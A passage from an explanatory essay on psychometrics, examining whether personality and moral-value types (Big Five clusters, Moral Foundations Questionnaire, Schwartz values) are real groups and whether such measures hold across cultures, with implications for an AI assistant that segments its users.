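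Freudenstein and colleagues reanalysed one of the four datasets and found that only 42% of respondents belonged to any of the four clusters. Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) report this figure in a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* and offer an explanation. They simulated people's scores on two traits by drawing them from a single skewed distribution with one peak, so the population contained no groups. When they applied the 2018 procedure, the best-fitting model had seven normal components, and three passed the test for "meaningful clusters". Those three contained 45.5% of the simulated people, close to the 42% in the real data. Katahira and colleagues note that Roeder and Wasserman, and later Bauer and Curran, had already described how mixtures of normal distributions can fit other shapes.

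The simulation shows that the 2018 procedure can find types where none exist, but not that it did so in the real data. Katahira and colleagues say they did not measure how much skew contributed.

In their *Reply to Katahira et al.* (2019), Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral accept that skew can create clusters. They also say that a skewed population and a mixture of seven normal groups are almost impossible to tell apart in practice. Even with 145,388 simulated people, they could only just reject the hypothesis that the data came from the mixture. But they argue that skew cannot explain their findings. They divided people into 32 cells according to whether each of the five traits was above or below average, then compared the number in each cell with the number in simulated data whose traits were equally skewed but unrelated. Three of the four types each correspond to one cell, and those three cells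 were among the five most overpopulated relative to the simulation.

This reply does not fully answer Katahira and colleagues. Their false clusters required both skew and some dependence between the traits, but the reply's comparison used skewed traits that were independent. Correlation puts more people in some cells without creating distinct groups. If two normally distributed traits have a correlation of 0.3, about 30% of people will be above average on both, compared with 25% if the traits were unrelated. Ones and Wiernik point out that the Big Five are correlated, and that psychologists already knew some combinations of traits were more common than others. The crowded cells are therefore good evidence that personality scores are not spread evenly, but they do not establish separate types.

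The two sides disagree less than the 2018 headlines suggested. Gerlach and colleagues, who identified the four types, write that they never claimed that each person can or should be classified, and that they see types as a structure within the continuous traits. In *Reply to: Four personality types may be neither robust nor exhaustive* (2019), they also share Freudenstein and colleagues' concern about using the types in assessment too early. A designer who assigns every user to a segment would be relying on a claim that Gerlach and colleagues did not make.

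Other large personality studies differ even in the number of clusters they find. *Personality types revisited* reviews samples of more than 1,000 people, some of which yielded three clusters, some four and some five. One team settled on three in Germany and four in Australia. According to the same review, two of the four types from 2018 had profiles that no earlier study had found. Research on values has a similar problem, with five clusters in some analyses of the European Social Survey and eight in another. Differences in samples and methods can produce such disagreement even when real groups exist, but we would also expect it if researchers were dividing a continuum, which has no correct number of parts.

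### Taxometric tests

Taxometric analysis is a family of methods that test for categories without assuming they exist. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed it to look for a "taxon", a category that exists in the population and not just in the researcher's scheme. Clinical psychologists often use it to decide whether a condition is categorical or a matter of degree (Ruscio and Wang, 2021, *Taxometric Analysis*).

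Many taxometric procedures examine how strongly items covary in different parts of the scale. In the family-duty example, a researcher could group people by their average on four of the items and compute the covariance of the other two items within each group. If there are two classes, people who average 0 on the four items are an even mixture of both, and the other two items have a covariance of 0.36. About 99% of people who average +0.6 belong to the upper class, and because the items are unrelated within a class, the covariance falls to about 0.02. If there is one normally distributed factor instead, the covariance is about 0.11 at every level. A graph of the covariances has a peak in the middle for two classes and is flat for one factor, although the overall covariance of the two items is 0.36 in both cases.

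Real graphs are rarely this clear, and for a long time researchers judged them by eye, which Ruscio and Wang acknowledge can be quite subjective. In 2007 Ruscio and colleagues introduced a more systematic approach. The researcher simulates two datasets that resemble the real one, one with categories and one with a continuum, and runs the same analysis on all three. The Comparison Curve Fit Index then measures which simulated graph the real graph resembles more. A value above 0.55 favours categories, a value below 0.45 favours a continuum, and values in between are ambiguous. In a test on simulated data with a known structure, averaging the index over several procedures gave the right answer 99.4% of the time.

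This change of method greatly reduced the share of findings that favoured a category. *Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2012) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles. The original researchers had interpreted 38.9% of them as evidence of a category, but the reviewers estimated that the true rate was about 14%. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) brought the total to 502 findings. Of the 185 that did not use the index, 58% favoured a category, compared with 17% of the 317 that did. Another 76% of those 317 favoured a continuum, and the rest were ambiguous. The average index for normal psychological differences, such as personality and attitudes, was 0.36, well inside the range for a continuum.

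The newer method might be biased against categories because it could miss very small groups, since few people in a sample would belong to them. Haslam and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. For example, larger samples should have revealed more small groups, but they gave slightly lower values of the index. Clinical samples, in which people with a disorder are far more common, also gave almost the same average as community samples (0.40 and 0.41).

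In their meta-analysis, Haslam and colleagues do not list moral foundations or Schwartz's values among the examples for their 17 areas of research, so the evidence on value types has to come from related characteristics. Most of these appear to be continuous. Among the studies in the meta-analysis, Denson, Iyer and Lickel found that explicit prejudice is continuous, and Beller and Bosse found the same for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for personal gain. The group of characteristics that includes racist attitudes, interest in science and a sense of vocation was consistently continuous as a whole.

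Religious fundamentalism is the exception. Beller and Kröger studied it in young people from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, and their findings on it mostly favoured a distinct category rather than a continuum. Haslam and colleagues leave it off their list of plausible categories because no independent group had replicated the result. The six psychological characteristics on the list include problem gambling, alcohol use disorder and autism. Haslam and colleagues note that most of their candidates involve specific behaviours, preferences or beliefs, and speculate that learning may sometimes push people into distinct categories. If distinct value types exist, this pattern suggests looking for them among commitments that people adopt as a whole, such as a strict religious code, before looking at how much people care about fairness.

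A standard taxometric analysis looks for one boundary on one characteristic, such as the line between people with and without a gambling problem, but a value typology usually concerns combinations of several values. Each value could vary smoothly while some combinations were unusually common, as Gerlach's team argued for personality. The taxometric evidence makes it unlikely that people divide sharply into those who care about tradition and those who do not, but it leaves open whether people cluster around particular combinations of values.

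### Why a few clusters predict well

In the experiment by Fehr, Epper and Senn, three types predicted new choices about as well as models of each individual did. This doesn't show that the types are distinct groups. A few groups can predict well even if everyone lies on a continuum, because dividing a single dimension into a few ranges preserves most of the information in it.

If people's scores on a value are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and we split people at the average, the upper half has an average score of 0.80 and the lower half −0.80. Replacing each person's score with the average for their half keeps 0.80², or 64%, of the variance. The three-way split that keeps the most variance, 81%, has cuts about 0.61 standard deviations above and below the average, which puts 27%, 46% and 27% of people in the three groups. The last column of the table shows how well the groups would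 predict an outcome that rises steadily with the value, if the exact score would explain 25% of the outcome's variance.

| Number of groups | Variance of the value kept | Variance of the outcome explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 3 | 81% | 20% |
| 4 | 88% | 22% |
| 8 | 97% | 24% |

Using four groups loses only 3 percentage points of predictive power, a difference that noise could easily hide in a real study. This small loss may also help explain why clusters of raters can predict ratings as well as individual value profiles do, as a later section describes.

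A few types capture much less of the variation between people when there are more dimensions. Two levels on each of five dimensions make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and three levels make 3⁵ = 243. With 243 combinations, a survey of 2,000 people would average about eight people per combination. Three levels on each of Schwartz's ten values would make 59,049 combinations, more than most surveys have respondents. A typology with only a few types must therefore ignore most of the differences. If five dimensions are independent and equally variable, the best division into two groups keeps 64% of the variance in one dimension and none of the variance in the other four, or about 13% of the total.

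People's values are correlated, which makes the problem smaller. If people who care about loyalty also tend to care about authority and purity, a single division into groups can capture something about all three. The number of types needed therefore depends partly on how many separate dimensions values have, which researchers have not settled even for the standard questionnaires. It also depends on the question a user asks. The advice about the father and the care home may depend mainly on one dimension, such as duty against independence, in which case a few groups could be enough. A general assistant that answers questions about money, religion, medicine and politics would draw on many dimensions, and the same few groups would leave out much of what matters.

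### Using types that are not natural groups

Even a type that is not a natural group is easier to communicate than a list of five scores, as Scientific American pointed out in its coverage of the personality study. Although their findings weigh heavily against categories, Haslam and colleagues accept that latent structure should not be the only basis for choosing between categories and dimensions. Doctors diagnose high blood pressure even though blood pressure varies continuously, because they have to decide whether to prescribe a drug.

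Medical researchers can choose the threshold for high blood pressure by studying where treatment begins to do more good than harm. Most value typologies have no such basis for their boundaries. A clustering algorithm places them where they best summarise the answers, without any information about which response would serve people on either side. Richard Robins, a personality researcher who was not involved in the 2018 study, told Scientific American that its clusters were the most valid estimate so far of how people group, but warned against arbitrarily drawing a circle around some of them. Revelle agreed and said that knowing someone's type would not help him understand that person very well.

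Segmentation can serve users in the middle worse than giving everyone the same answer. Suppose an assistant splits users into two halves by their score on family duty and aims each answer at the average member of the half, 0.80 standard deviations above or below the population average. Someone who scores 0, the population average, then gets an answer aimed 0.80 standard deviations away, while an answer aimed at the population average would have suited them exactly. If scores are normally distributed, that single answer also fits better for everyone else within 0.40 standard deviations of the average, though by a smaller margin. This group makes up about 31% of users. Hardly anyone would be in this position if there were two well-separated groups, so whether the types are distinct matters even to an engineer who cares only about results.

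A third segment for people in the middle would solve this particular problem. With the best division into three, nobody gets an answer aimed farther from their own position than the common answer would be. Carroll and colleagues' typology of AI users includes a similar segment, the "balanced moderates".

Another solution is to keep the type as a reference point and measure how closely each person resembles it. Ones and Wiernik note that employers already use tests of this kind. Integrity tests, for example, give each applicant a score, not a label, for a combination of high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism. An assistant could similarly measure how closely the user's earlier answers fit the "family and tradition" type, and give the father's claims more space when the fit is closer.

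## How many moral values the questionnaires measure

Researchers who build value types from a questionnaire usually cluster people by their scores on its scales. The MFQ, for example, gives each person five scores, each the average of six answers. Such an average describes a person well only if the six answers reflect the same concern. The purity scale asks about both whether God would approve of an action and whether the action was disgusting. A devout person who isn't squeamish and a squeamish atheist could therefore get the same purity score, and a clustering algorithm would treat them as alike on purity.

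A questionnaire can also measure one concern several times. Suppose the loyalty, authority and purity scales all measure attachment to tradition. Two people who differ by one point on tradition then differ by one point on all three scales, so the squared distance between them is 3, compared with 1 for two people who differ by one point on care alone. An algorithm that groups people by these distances will mostly separate traditional people from untraditional ones, whatever the researchers call the types.

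### Factor analysis and measures of fit

Factor analysis helps researchers work out which items measure the same thing by explaining the correlations among many items with a few continuous factors. In exploratory factor analysis, researchers choose the number of factors, and the algorithm estimates how strongly each item loads on each factor. In confirmatory factor analysis, they also specify in advance which factor each item belongs to, and usually set its other loadings to zero. They then compare the correlations the model predicts between each pair of items with those in the data.

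The MFQ's 30 items have 465 variances and covariances. The standard five-factor model represents them with 70 parameters: 30 loadings, 30 variances specific to single items, and 10 correlations between factors. This leaves 395 degrees of freedom. The chi-squared statistic measures the gap between the model's predictions and the data, and it should be close to the degrees of freedom if the model is exactly right. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates fitted the model to the answers of 2,039 people in the UK. Chi-squared was 4,752, which is 4,357 above the degrees of freedom.

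In a large sample, chi-squared can be far too high even when the model is nearly right. Researchers therefore rely on fit indices, which put the misfit on a standard scale:

- **The comparative fit index (CFI)** compares the model with a baseline in which no item is related to any other. The published figures imply that the baseline's chi-squared was about 15,800 too high, so the CFI is 1 − 4,357/15,800, or 0.72. Higher is better, up to a maximum of 1.
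- **The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA)** adjusts the misfit for the sample size and the degrees of freedom. Here it is √(4,357 / (395 × 2,038)), or 0.074. Lower is better.
- **The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR)** is the typical difference between the correlations that the model predicts and those in the data. Lower is better.

The usual cut-offs, which the statisticians Hu and Bentler proposed in 1999, are a CFI of at least 0.95, an RMSEA of at most 0.06 and an SRMR of at most 0.08.

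A model's average error can be acceptable even when it badly mispredicts the correlation between two items. In the earlier example of six items about family duty, every pair correlated at 0.36. If two of the items instead correlated at 0.60 and the model still predicted 0.36 for every pair, the SRMR would be only about 0.05.

The indices can also disagree. In the largest early sample, of 26,014 people in the United States, the five-factor model of the MFQ passed on the RMSEA (0.048) but failed badly on the CFI (0.824). Weak correlations between items can produce this pattern. They leave the baseline model with little misfit, so even a small misfit in the five-factor model can be large by comparison.

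### Five foundations, or two, or three

Graham and colleagues, who developed the MFQ, compared models with one to six factors and found that five fitted best. Later studies mostly agree, but the five-factor model still fits poorly. None of the published results that Zakharin and Bates list for the full questionnaire reaches a CFI of 0.95. The five-factor model scored 0.829 in a national sample of 3,994 New Zealanders, 0.749 in a representative sample of 874 Finns and 0.679 among 540 Swedish students.

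The comparison between two and five factors also favours five from the start. The two-factor model, with one individualising and one binding factor, is the special case of the five-factor model in which care and fairness correlate perfectly and the three binding foundations do too. The five-factor model can therefore never fit worse, and in a sample of thousands even a slight departure from perfect correlation will count in its favour. In the UK sample, going from two factors to five raised the CFI only from 0.699 to 0.724.

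Researchers who start with an exploratory analysis often find fewer factors. Moreira, Souza and Guerra found two, binding and individualising, among 341 Brazilian adults, and confirmed them with another 371 after dropping some items. A Dutch study, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, describes a competing three-factor model based on Richard Shweder's distinction between the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity.

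Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, found a different set of three factors, which they called traditionalism, compassion and liberty. They gave the MFQ and nine extra items about liberty to 428 British voters. Parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that explain more variance than factors in random data would, indicated five factors. But the fourth had only two items, both of which also loaded on the first factor, and the fifth had only three items. They therefore kept three factors.

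They tested this model on another 322 people. Its CFI was initially 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the original five factors, and rose to 0.87 after they removed the items that fitted worst. Comparing 0.87 with 0.73 overstates the new model's advantage, because the researchers chose its 18 remaining items using the same data, while the original model was tested on all 30. The fair comparison is between 0.77 and 0.73, which are both poor.

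The correlations between the scales are better evidence for fewer dimensions. In the second sample, loyalty and authority scores had a correlation of 0.73. Measurement noise weakens such correlations, and a standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. These were 0.74 and 0.79, so the corrected correlation is about 0.95. The same calculation gives 0.91 for authority and purity, 0.87 for loyalty and purity, and 0.93 for care and fairness. The correction is approximate, but it suggests that five scores gave little more information about these people than two would have.

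### Question formats and answering styles

People may respond differently to the MFQ's two question formats, relevance and agreement, whatever the topic. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 370 young adults from Punjab in Pakistan and found two main factors, one containing relevance items and the other agreement items, each drawn from all five foundations. Clustering these people on their answers could therefore sort them by how they respond to a question format. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed five samples totalling 464,229 people and found that a model fitted much better when it allowed for the two formats.

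Zakharin and Bates built the most complete model of the questionnaire. They kept care and fairness as they were but split the three binding foundations into five:

- purity, about disgusting or unnatural acts
- sanctity, about God's approval, chastity and the separate roles of men and women
- loyalty to clan, meaning family and one's immediate group
- loyalty to country
- hierarchy, about respect for authority and order

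They developed the model on half of the UK sample, confirmed it on the other half, and then tested it on four datasets that other teams had collected. The table gives the CFI of three models in each sample.

| Sample | People | Two factors | Five factors | Seven foundations and six other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK students and local residents | 2,039 | 0.699 | 0.724 | 0.964 |
| Visitors to a research website, mostly Western | 7,130 | 0.750 | 0.813 | 0.971 |
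| US online workers, 2014 | 1,052 | 0.746 | 0.816 | 0.964 |
| US online workers, 2018 | 591 | 0.698 | 0.801 | 0.969 |
| Chinese students | 452 | 0.585 | 0.607 | 0.932 |

These are the best results reported for the full MFQ, but most of the improvement came from changes other than the new foundations. In the UK sample, adding a factor for each question format raised the CFI from 0.724 to 0.839. In the half that Zakharin and Bates used to develop the model, letting items load directly on broad individualising and binding factors added 0.058. Splitting the foundations added only 0.017, and two general factors then added 0.045. The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which the changes were made, but the questionnaire clearly measures a lot besides foundations.

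The model is also much more complicated than the original five-factor model, using 202 numbers rather than 70 to reproduce the 465 variances and covariances. The Tucker–Lewis index, which resembles the CFI but penalises complexity more heavily, reached 0.95 only in the sample of 7,130.

In this model, each answer depends on the foundation, the broad group it belongs to, the question format, a factor that runs from left-wing to right-wing views, and a tendency to give high or low ratings to everything. A researcher who averages the six loyalty items gets a mixture of all five. The rating tendency is a particular problem for typologies because it could reflect either strong moral concern in general or just a habit of agreeing, and the MFQ has no reverse-worded items to help tell them apart. If a clustering algorithm finds a type that scores high on every foundation, some of its members may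 simply prefer the upper end of the scale.

### Concerns the questionnaire leaves out

Factor analysis can only find concerns that the questionnaire's items cover. In *Mapping morality with a compass*, Curry, Jones Chesters and Van Lissa (2019) argue that the MFQ leaves out large parts of morality. Their theory, morality-as-cooperation, holds that moral rules are solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. Using game theory to distinguish these problems, they predict seven moral domains: helping family, loyalty to one's group, reciprocity, bravery, respect for superiors, fair division and property rights.

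By this account, the MFQ combines reciprocity and fair division under "fairness" although they solve different problems, and it has no items about reciprocity or bravery. Care and purity are not tied to any one form of cooperation, so Curry and colleagues predicted that neither would be a coherent domain. They wrote a questionnaire with a scale for each of the seven domains, and report that four studies supported its seven factors but not the MFQ's five. The MFQ's model fit better when they added factors for the two question formats. Zakharin and Bates report a CFI of 0.910 for the MFQ in that study's sample of 1,042 people in the UK, still short of 0.95.

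The evidence that care is incoherent is weak, since all six care items stayed together in Zakharin and Bates's model. The complaint about missing content is more serious. Curry and colleagues count only two MFQ items that concern relatives. The loyalty item is about being loyal to family members who have done something wrong, and the fairness item appears to be about rich children inheriting money. Neither is about looking after an ageing parent. A typology built on the MFQ would therefore sort users who ask about the father and the care home without measuring the concern that matters most to their question.

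### The revised questionnaire

Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, developed the MFQ-2 in response to such criticisms. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They dropped the relevance format and wrote 116 new statements for respondents to rate by how well each describes them. They cut these to 50 after several rounds of testing in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, then to the final 36 using data from 3,902 people in 19 other countries.

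The team defined the six foundations before collecting any data. In the early rounds it analysed the items of each foundation separately, and in the 19-country study it set the algorithm to extract six factors. The results therefore show that six factors can describe the answers, but not that six is the right number. The decision to split fairness into equality and proportionality has independent support, because scores for the two had an average correlation of only 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. A single fairness score would have hidden the difference between people who want equal incomes and people who want hard workers to earn more.

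An exploratory model of all 3,902 people fitted very well, with a CFI of 0.979, an RMSEA of 0.024 and an SRMR of 0.023. A confirmatory model across the 19 countries had a CFI of 0.896, an RMSEA of 0.052 and an SRMR of 0.070. Atari and colleagues describe this as a good fit, although the CFI misses the usual cut-off. The confirmatory model was stricter because it allowed each of the 36 items only one loading, while the exploratory model let every item load on all six factors (216 loadings), and because it had to fit each country instead of one pooled sample. The exploratory CFI also overstates the fit, because the researchers had just used the same people's answers to discard 14 items that loaded on more than one factor.

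The confirmatory figure is more relevant to a typology because researchers score the MFQ-2 by averaging each scale's six items and ignoring the items' loadings on other factors.

Seven of the 36 items had loadings below 0.30 on their own factor: three for purity, two for loyalty and two for proportionality. The purity items about treating the body as a temple, preferring natural medicines and disliking foul language loaded at 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29, while those about chastity and virginity before marriage loaded at 0.84 and 0.79. The purity factor is therefore mostly about sexual restraint. The three loyalty items about one's country loaded at 0.70 to 0.83, while an item about the loyalty of a sports team's members loaded at 0.10. An assistant that knows only that a user scores high on "purity" or "loyalty" could easily misunderstand what the score means.

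### Tests in Ghana and Turkey

*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalysed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana. The six-factor model had a CFI of 0.980, an RMSEA of 0.043 and an SRMR of 0.052. A model that grouped the six factors under individualising and binding fitted almost equally well, with a CFI of 0.978. These CFIs are not directly comparable with the 0.896 above, because the researchers' estimation method tends to produce higher values.

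The two broader groupings, individualising and binding, had a correlation of 0.97, so they were barely distinguishable. Researchers usually want a reliability of at least 0.70, but the individualising scale, which combined care and equality, reached only 0.40, and the purity scale reached 0.58. Atari and colleagues had already found that the split between individualising and binding was uncommon. In 16 of their 19 countries, all six foundations formed a single group.

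The Ghanaian figures also show that a model can fit well and still give a typology little support. Every foundation except equality loaded above 0.90 on its broader grouping. The correlation between care and any binding foundation must therefore exceed 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.79, and the binding foundations must correlate even more strongly with one another. The six-factor model fits because it reproduces these correlations accurately, but it also implies that most trainees who scored high on one foundation scored high on nearly all of them. Clustering trainees on the six scores would mainly separate high scorers from low scorers, with some additional variation in equality.

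In Turkey, *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 in the Turkish Context* (2024) reported an excellent fit for the MFQ-2's six factors in a quasi-representative sample of 1,099 people. Participants also completed the morality-as-cooperation questionnaire and tasks with real incentives. The MFQ-2 explained more of the variation in the other psychological measures. But the cooperation questionnaire was better at predicting generous and cooperative behaviour, so a better factor structure does not guarantee better predictions of what people do.

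Both tests support the six scales as a description of how people answer the MFQ-2, but they don't settle whether there are six moral concerns. According to the Ghanaian study, Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in the United States and the UK and again had to split loyalty into group and national factors.

### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz's theory avoids part of this dispute because it treats the ten values as neighbouring regions of a circle, not as separate factors.

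In an idealised version, ten values sit 36 degrees apart around the circle, and the correlation between any two is the cosine of the angle between them. Neighbours then correlate at 0.81, values two steps apart at 0.31, and opposites at −1. A factor analysis of these correlations would find two factors, one for each dimension of the circle, and it would still find two if researchers divided the circle into 19 values. The number of values therefore depends on how much detail the researcher wants. Schwartz and colleagues did distinguish all 19, but that is possible without boundaries between the values, just as people can tell red from orange although the spectrum has no line between them.

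Researchers can also summarise a person's priorities as a direction on the circle and how strongly the person favours it. Suppose a typology divides the circle into four equal segments, with a boundary at 45 degrees. People at 44 and 46 degrees belong to different types despite having nearly the same priorities. The type that starts at 45 degrees also includes people at 134 degrees, whose priorities are almost unrelated to those of people at 46 degrees.

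As with personality traits, people could still cluster around particular combinations of values. But the theory gives no reason to expect clusters, or to expect them in any particular place, so evidence for value types has to come entirely from how people are spread around the circle.

### Useful predictions from a poorly fitting model

Defenders of the MFQ can reply that a model may fit badly and still produce useful scores. Fit indices measure how well a model reproduces the correlations among the items, while a designer wants to predict something outside the questionnaire. Zakharin and Bates, despite their criticisms, cite evidence that MFQ scores predict voting better than demographics alone. The cut-offs for fit are also conventions, and a CFI of 0.94 is not much worse than 0.95.

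The reply is correct, but good predictions do not show that a questionnaire has the right number of scales. Harper and Rhodes used their three scores, along with political orientation and other information, to predict how people intended to vote in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Their model's pseudo-R², a rough measure of explained variation, was 0.512, compared with 0.468 in an earlier analysis of the same survey that used six foundation scores. Of the three new scores, only liberty made a significant difference, and the original MFQ doesn't measure liberty.

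Poor fit can also distort predictions. Wormley and colleagues found that accounting for the two question formats changed how strongly the foundations correlated with attitudes, thinking styles and moral decisions. An earlier conference poster, *You Are Measuring Moral Foundations Wrong, and It Makes a Big Difference* (Wormley, Grimm and colleagues, 2022), reported a large effect on predictions of political attitudes.

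Some of the items' predictive success may come from their political content. Two of the loyalty items concern love of one's country and pride in its history, which conservatives tend to endorse. Harper and Rhodes describe an experiment in which Voelkel and Brandt asked about loyalty to a labour union instead, and many liberals endorsed it. A low loyalty score can therefore help predict someone's vote even if that person is intensely loyal to a union, family or friends.

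The defence holds when a system predicts the kind of outcome that researchers have already tested, such as a political attitude in a similar population. It doesn't cover an assistant that assumes, because a scale is called "loyalty", that a user with a low score will feel little obligation to an ageing father.

Designers can test how much the number of values matters before they adopt a typology. They could cluster the same people twice, on the five original scores and on the seven that Zakharin and Bates propose, and count how many are grouped with different people the second time. If many are, the types depend on an unresolved dispute about the questionnaire, and designers have no good reason to treat either set of types as the users' real values.

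## Whether value measures mean the same thing across cultures

A company with users in many countries would probably translate one questionnaire and score everyone's answers the same way. Suppose the questionnaire includes the statement that children should look after their ageing parents. In a country with few care homes, many people might agree because nobody else would do it. In a country with good public care, people might agree only if they have a strong sense of family duty. Two users with the same sense of duty would then give different answers, and the company's system could label one "family and tradition" and the other "independence".

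The third premise of the argument for segmentation, which requires measurement invariance, rules this out.

### What each level of invariance permits

A factor model divides a person's answer to an item into three parts:

item = intercept + loading × factor + error

The intercept is the average answer among people who score zero on the factor. The loading is how much the average answer rises when the factor rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer. In the example about parents, a shortage of care homes raises the intercept because it makes people agree more at every level of duty.

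Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- **Configural invariance:** The same items measure the same factors in every group, but the loadings and intercepts can differ. This does not permit any numerical comparison between groups.
- **Metric invariance:** The loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as how steeply a sense of duty rises with age in each country.
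- **Scalar invariance:** The intercepts are equal too. Researchers can then compare averages, such as whether people in one country feel more duty than people in another.

To test these levels, researchers first fit a model that lets the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then refit it with equal loadings, and then with equal intercepts as well. If a step lowers the CFI by more than about 0.01, they usually conclude that the groups lack that level of invariance. Leitgöb and colleagues cite a 2014 review suggesting that very few comparative studies in the social sciences ran such tests before comparing groups.

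Sorting people by a common cut-off requires equal loadings as well as equal intercepts. Suppose an item has an intercept of zero in two countries, but a loading of 0.7 in the first and 0.35 in the second. An average answer of 0.7 then corresponds to a factor score of 1 in the first country and 2 in the second. If the factor follows a standard normal distribution in both, about 16% of people in the first country score above that point, compared with about 2% in the second.

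### Identical values, different scores

Countries A and B have identical values. In both, a sense of family duty is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The company measures it with four items, each with a loading of 0.7 and an error variance of 0.51. All four intercepts are 0 in country A, but two are 0.4 in country B, perhaps because the translation made those statements milder.

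1. Each person's score is the average of their four answers. The average score is 0 in country A and (0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.2 in country B.
2. The variance of the scores is 0.7² + 0.51/4 = 0.6175 in both countries, so the standard deviation is 0.786.
3. The company puts everyone above country A's median in the "high duty" group. In country B, this cut-off is 0.2 / 0.786 = 0.25 standard deviations below the average, so 60% of people are above it.

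One person in ten in country B therefore gets the "high duty" label only because of the two intercepts. A stricter cut-off makes the relative error larger. A cut-off that selects the top 10% of people in country A selects 15% in country B.

A longer questionnaire would not help if half of its items still had the higher intercept. Extra items would average out random errors but not the bias of 0.2, and the share of country B in the "high" group would rise slightly, to 61%.

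| Intercepts in country B | Share of B above A's median | Share of B above the cut-off for A's top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in A | 50% | 10% |
| Two of four higher by 0.4 | 60% | 15% |
| All four higher by 0.4 | 69% | 22% |

The last row shows a limit of invariance tests. If every intercept is higher by the same amount in country B, the answers look exactly as they would if the intercepts were equal and people there had a stronger sense of duty, so the questionnaire would pass the test for scalar invariance. This could happen if people in country B tend to give higher ratings to everything. Passing the test is necessary for comparing averages, but it does not guarantee that the comparison is fair.

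### The original questionnaire in 27 countries and in 30

The MFQ performed poorly in its most demanding cross-cultural test. Iurino and Saucier (2020) analyzed responses from students in 27 countries to its 20-item short form, which has four items per foundation. They divided the countries into three sets of nine, each with a similar mix of world regions, so they could revise the model on one set and test it on another.

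The standard five-factor model failed in all nine countries of the first set. In each country, at least two factors had an estimated correlation above 1, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the data can support. Iurino and Saucier then pooled these countries' answers and rotated the factors to match the original theory as closely as possible. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended foundation.

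A revised model based on these results ran in six of the nine countries in the second set. Across those six, the CFI was 0.870 when loadings and intercepts could differ between countries, 0.819 with equal loadings, and 0.621 with equal intercepts as well. The two drops, of 0.051 and 0.198, are far larger than the usual limit of 0.01. In the third set, the revised model ran in only two of the nine countries and a simplified version in three. Even in those countries, the fit was poor, with CFIs between 0.77 and 0.85.

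The study's limitations were that most samples had 200 to 400 people, everyone answered the items in the same order, and the short form had too few items to separate the foundations from the two question formats. But other questionnaires did better with the same participants. For example, a survey of general beliefs about how the world works failed to run in only two countries. An international team developed that survey from the start, whereas the MFQ originated in the West.

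Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019) came to a more favourable conclusion in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*. They tested the short form in data from 30 societies and reported that the five factors appeared in both Western and non-Western cultures, although the items' loadings differed between the two.

The different levels of analysis may explain much of the disagreement. Iurino and Saucier required the original model to work in each country separately, while Doğruyol and colleagues compared Western with non-Western societies. Combining countries provides more data but can hide the countries where the model fails. Even the favourable result, the same factors with different loadings, shows configural but not metric invariance, so it gives a company no basis for applying one cut-off to both Western and non-Western users.

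### Groups within one country

A typology confined to one country is more likely to meet the third premise. Nilsson tested the full MFQ on 2,282 Swedish adults and compared groups by sex, age, education, income, religiosity and politics. In most of these comparisons, the loadings and intercepts were similar enough to pass the usual tests.

The main exceptions were people with very little education or very low incomes, whose answers fitted the models less well. The MFQ's developers relied on online volunteers with far more education than average, so their model may not describe everyone else. Nilsson also notes that immigrants from Africa, the Middle East and Asia are overrepresented among less-educated and unemployed people in Sweden, but the surveys did not record where participants were born. A company that tests its questionnaire on typical early users could easily miss the same groups.

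A subset of 607 people also answered questions about liberty. When Nilsson combined these questions into one factor, requiring equal intercepts across left, centre and right lowered the CFI by about 0.03. The drop was only 0.008 when Nilsson separated lifestyle freedom from freedom from government. The single scale had mixed two kinds of liberty that matter to different parts of the political spectrum. When a scale mixes values in this way, researchers can sometimes solve the invariance problem by measuring the values more precisely.

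Sweden may be an unusually easy case because it is relatively egalitarian. In the United States, Davis and colleagues compared Black and White students and found equal loadings but unequal intercepts. Using the same cut-off for everyone could therefore sort people differently by race, even within one country.

### The alignment method

The MFQ-2 has six items for each foundation, so a test in 19 countries involves 114 intercepts per foundation. It is unrealistic to expect all 19 versions of each to be exactly equal. Atari and colleagues therefore used the alignment method, which assumes that most loadings and intercepts are about the same everywhere and that a few are very different. It has two steps:

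1. Fit the same factor model in every country, with each country's factor average set to 0 and its variance to 1. At this stage, any real difference in average values appears as a difference in the intercepts.
2. Choose a new factor average and variance for each country so that the loadings and intercepts become as similar as possible. The method prefers a few large differences to many medium ones.

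In the earlier example, the first step would give intercepts of 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 in country B, compared with 0 for all four items in country A. If only one item had been higher, the method would have treated it as the exception and correctly estimated that the countries score equally on duty. With two items on each side, the method cannot distinguish between two explanations. The countries may score equally on duty, with two items having higher intercepts in country B, or people in country B may score 0.4 / 0.7 = 0.57 higher on duty, with the other two items having lower intercepts there. The method works only if most items are comparable, which the answers alone cannot prove.

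Almost all the loadings of the MFQ-2 were comparable across the 19 countries, and the only exceptions were for purity (2.6%). The intercepts varied more. The table gives the percentages that Atari and colleagues report and the numbers they imply.
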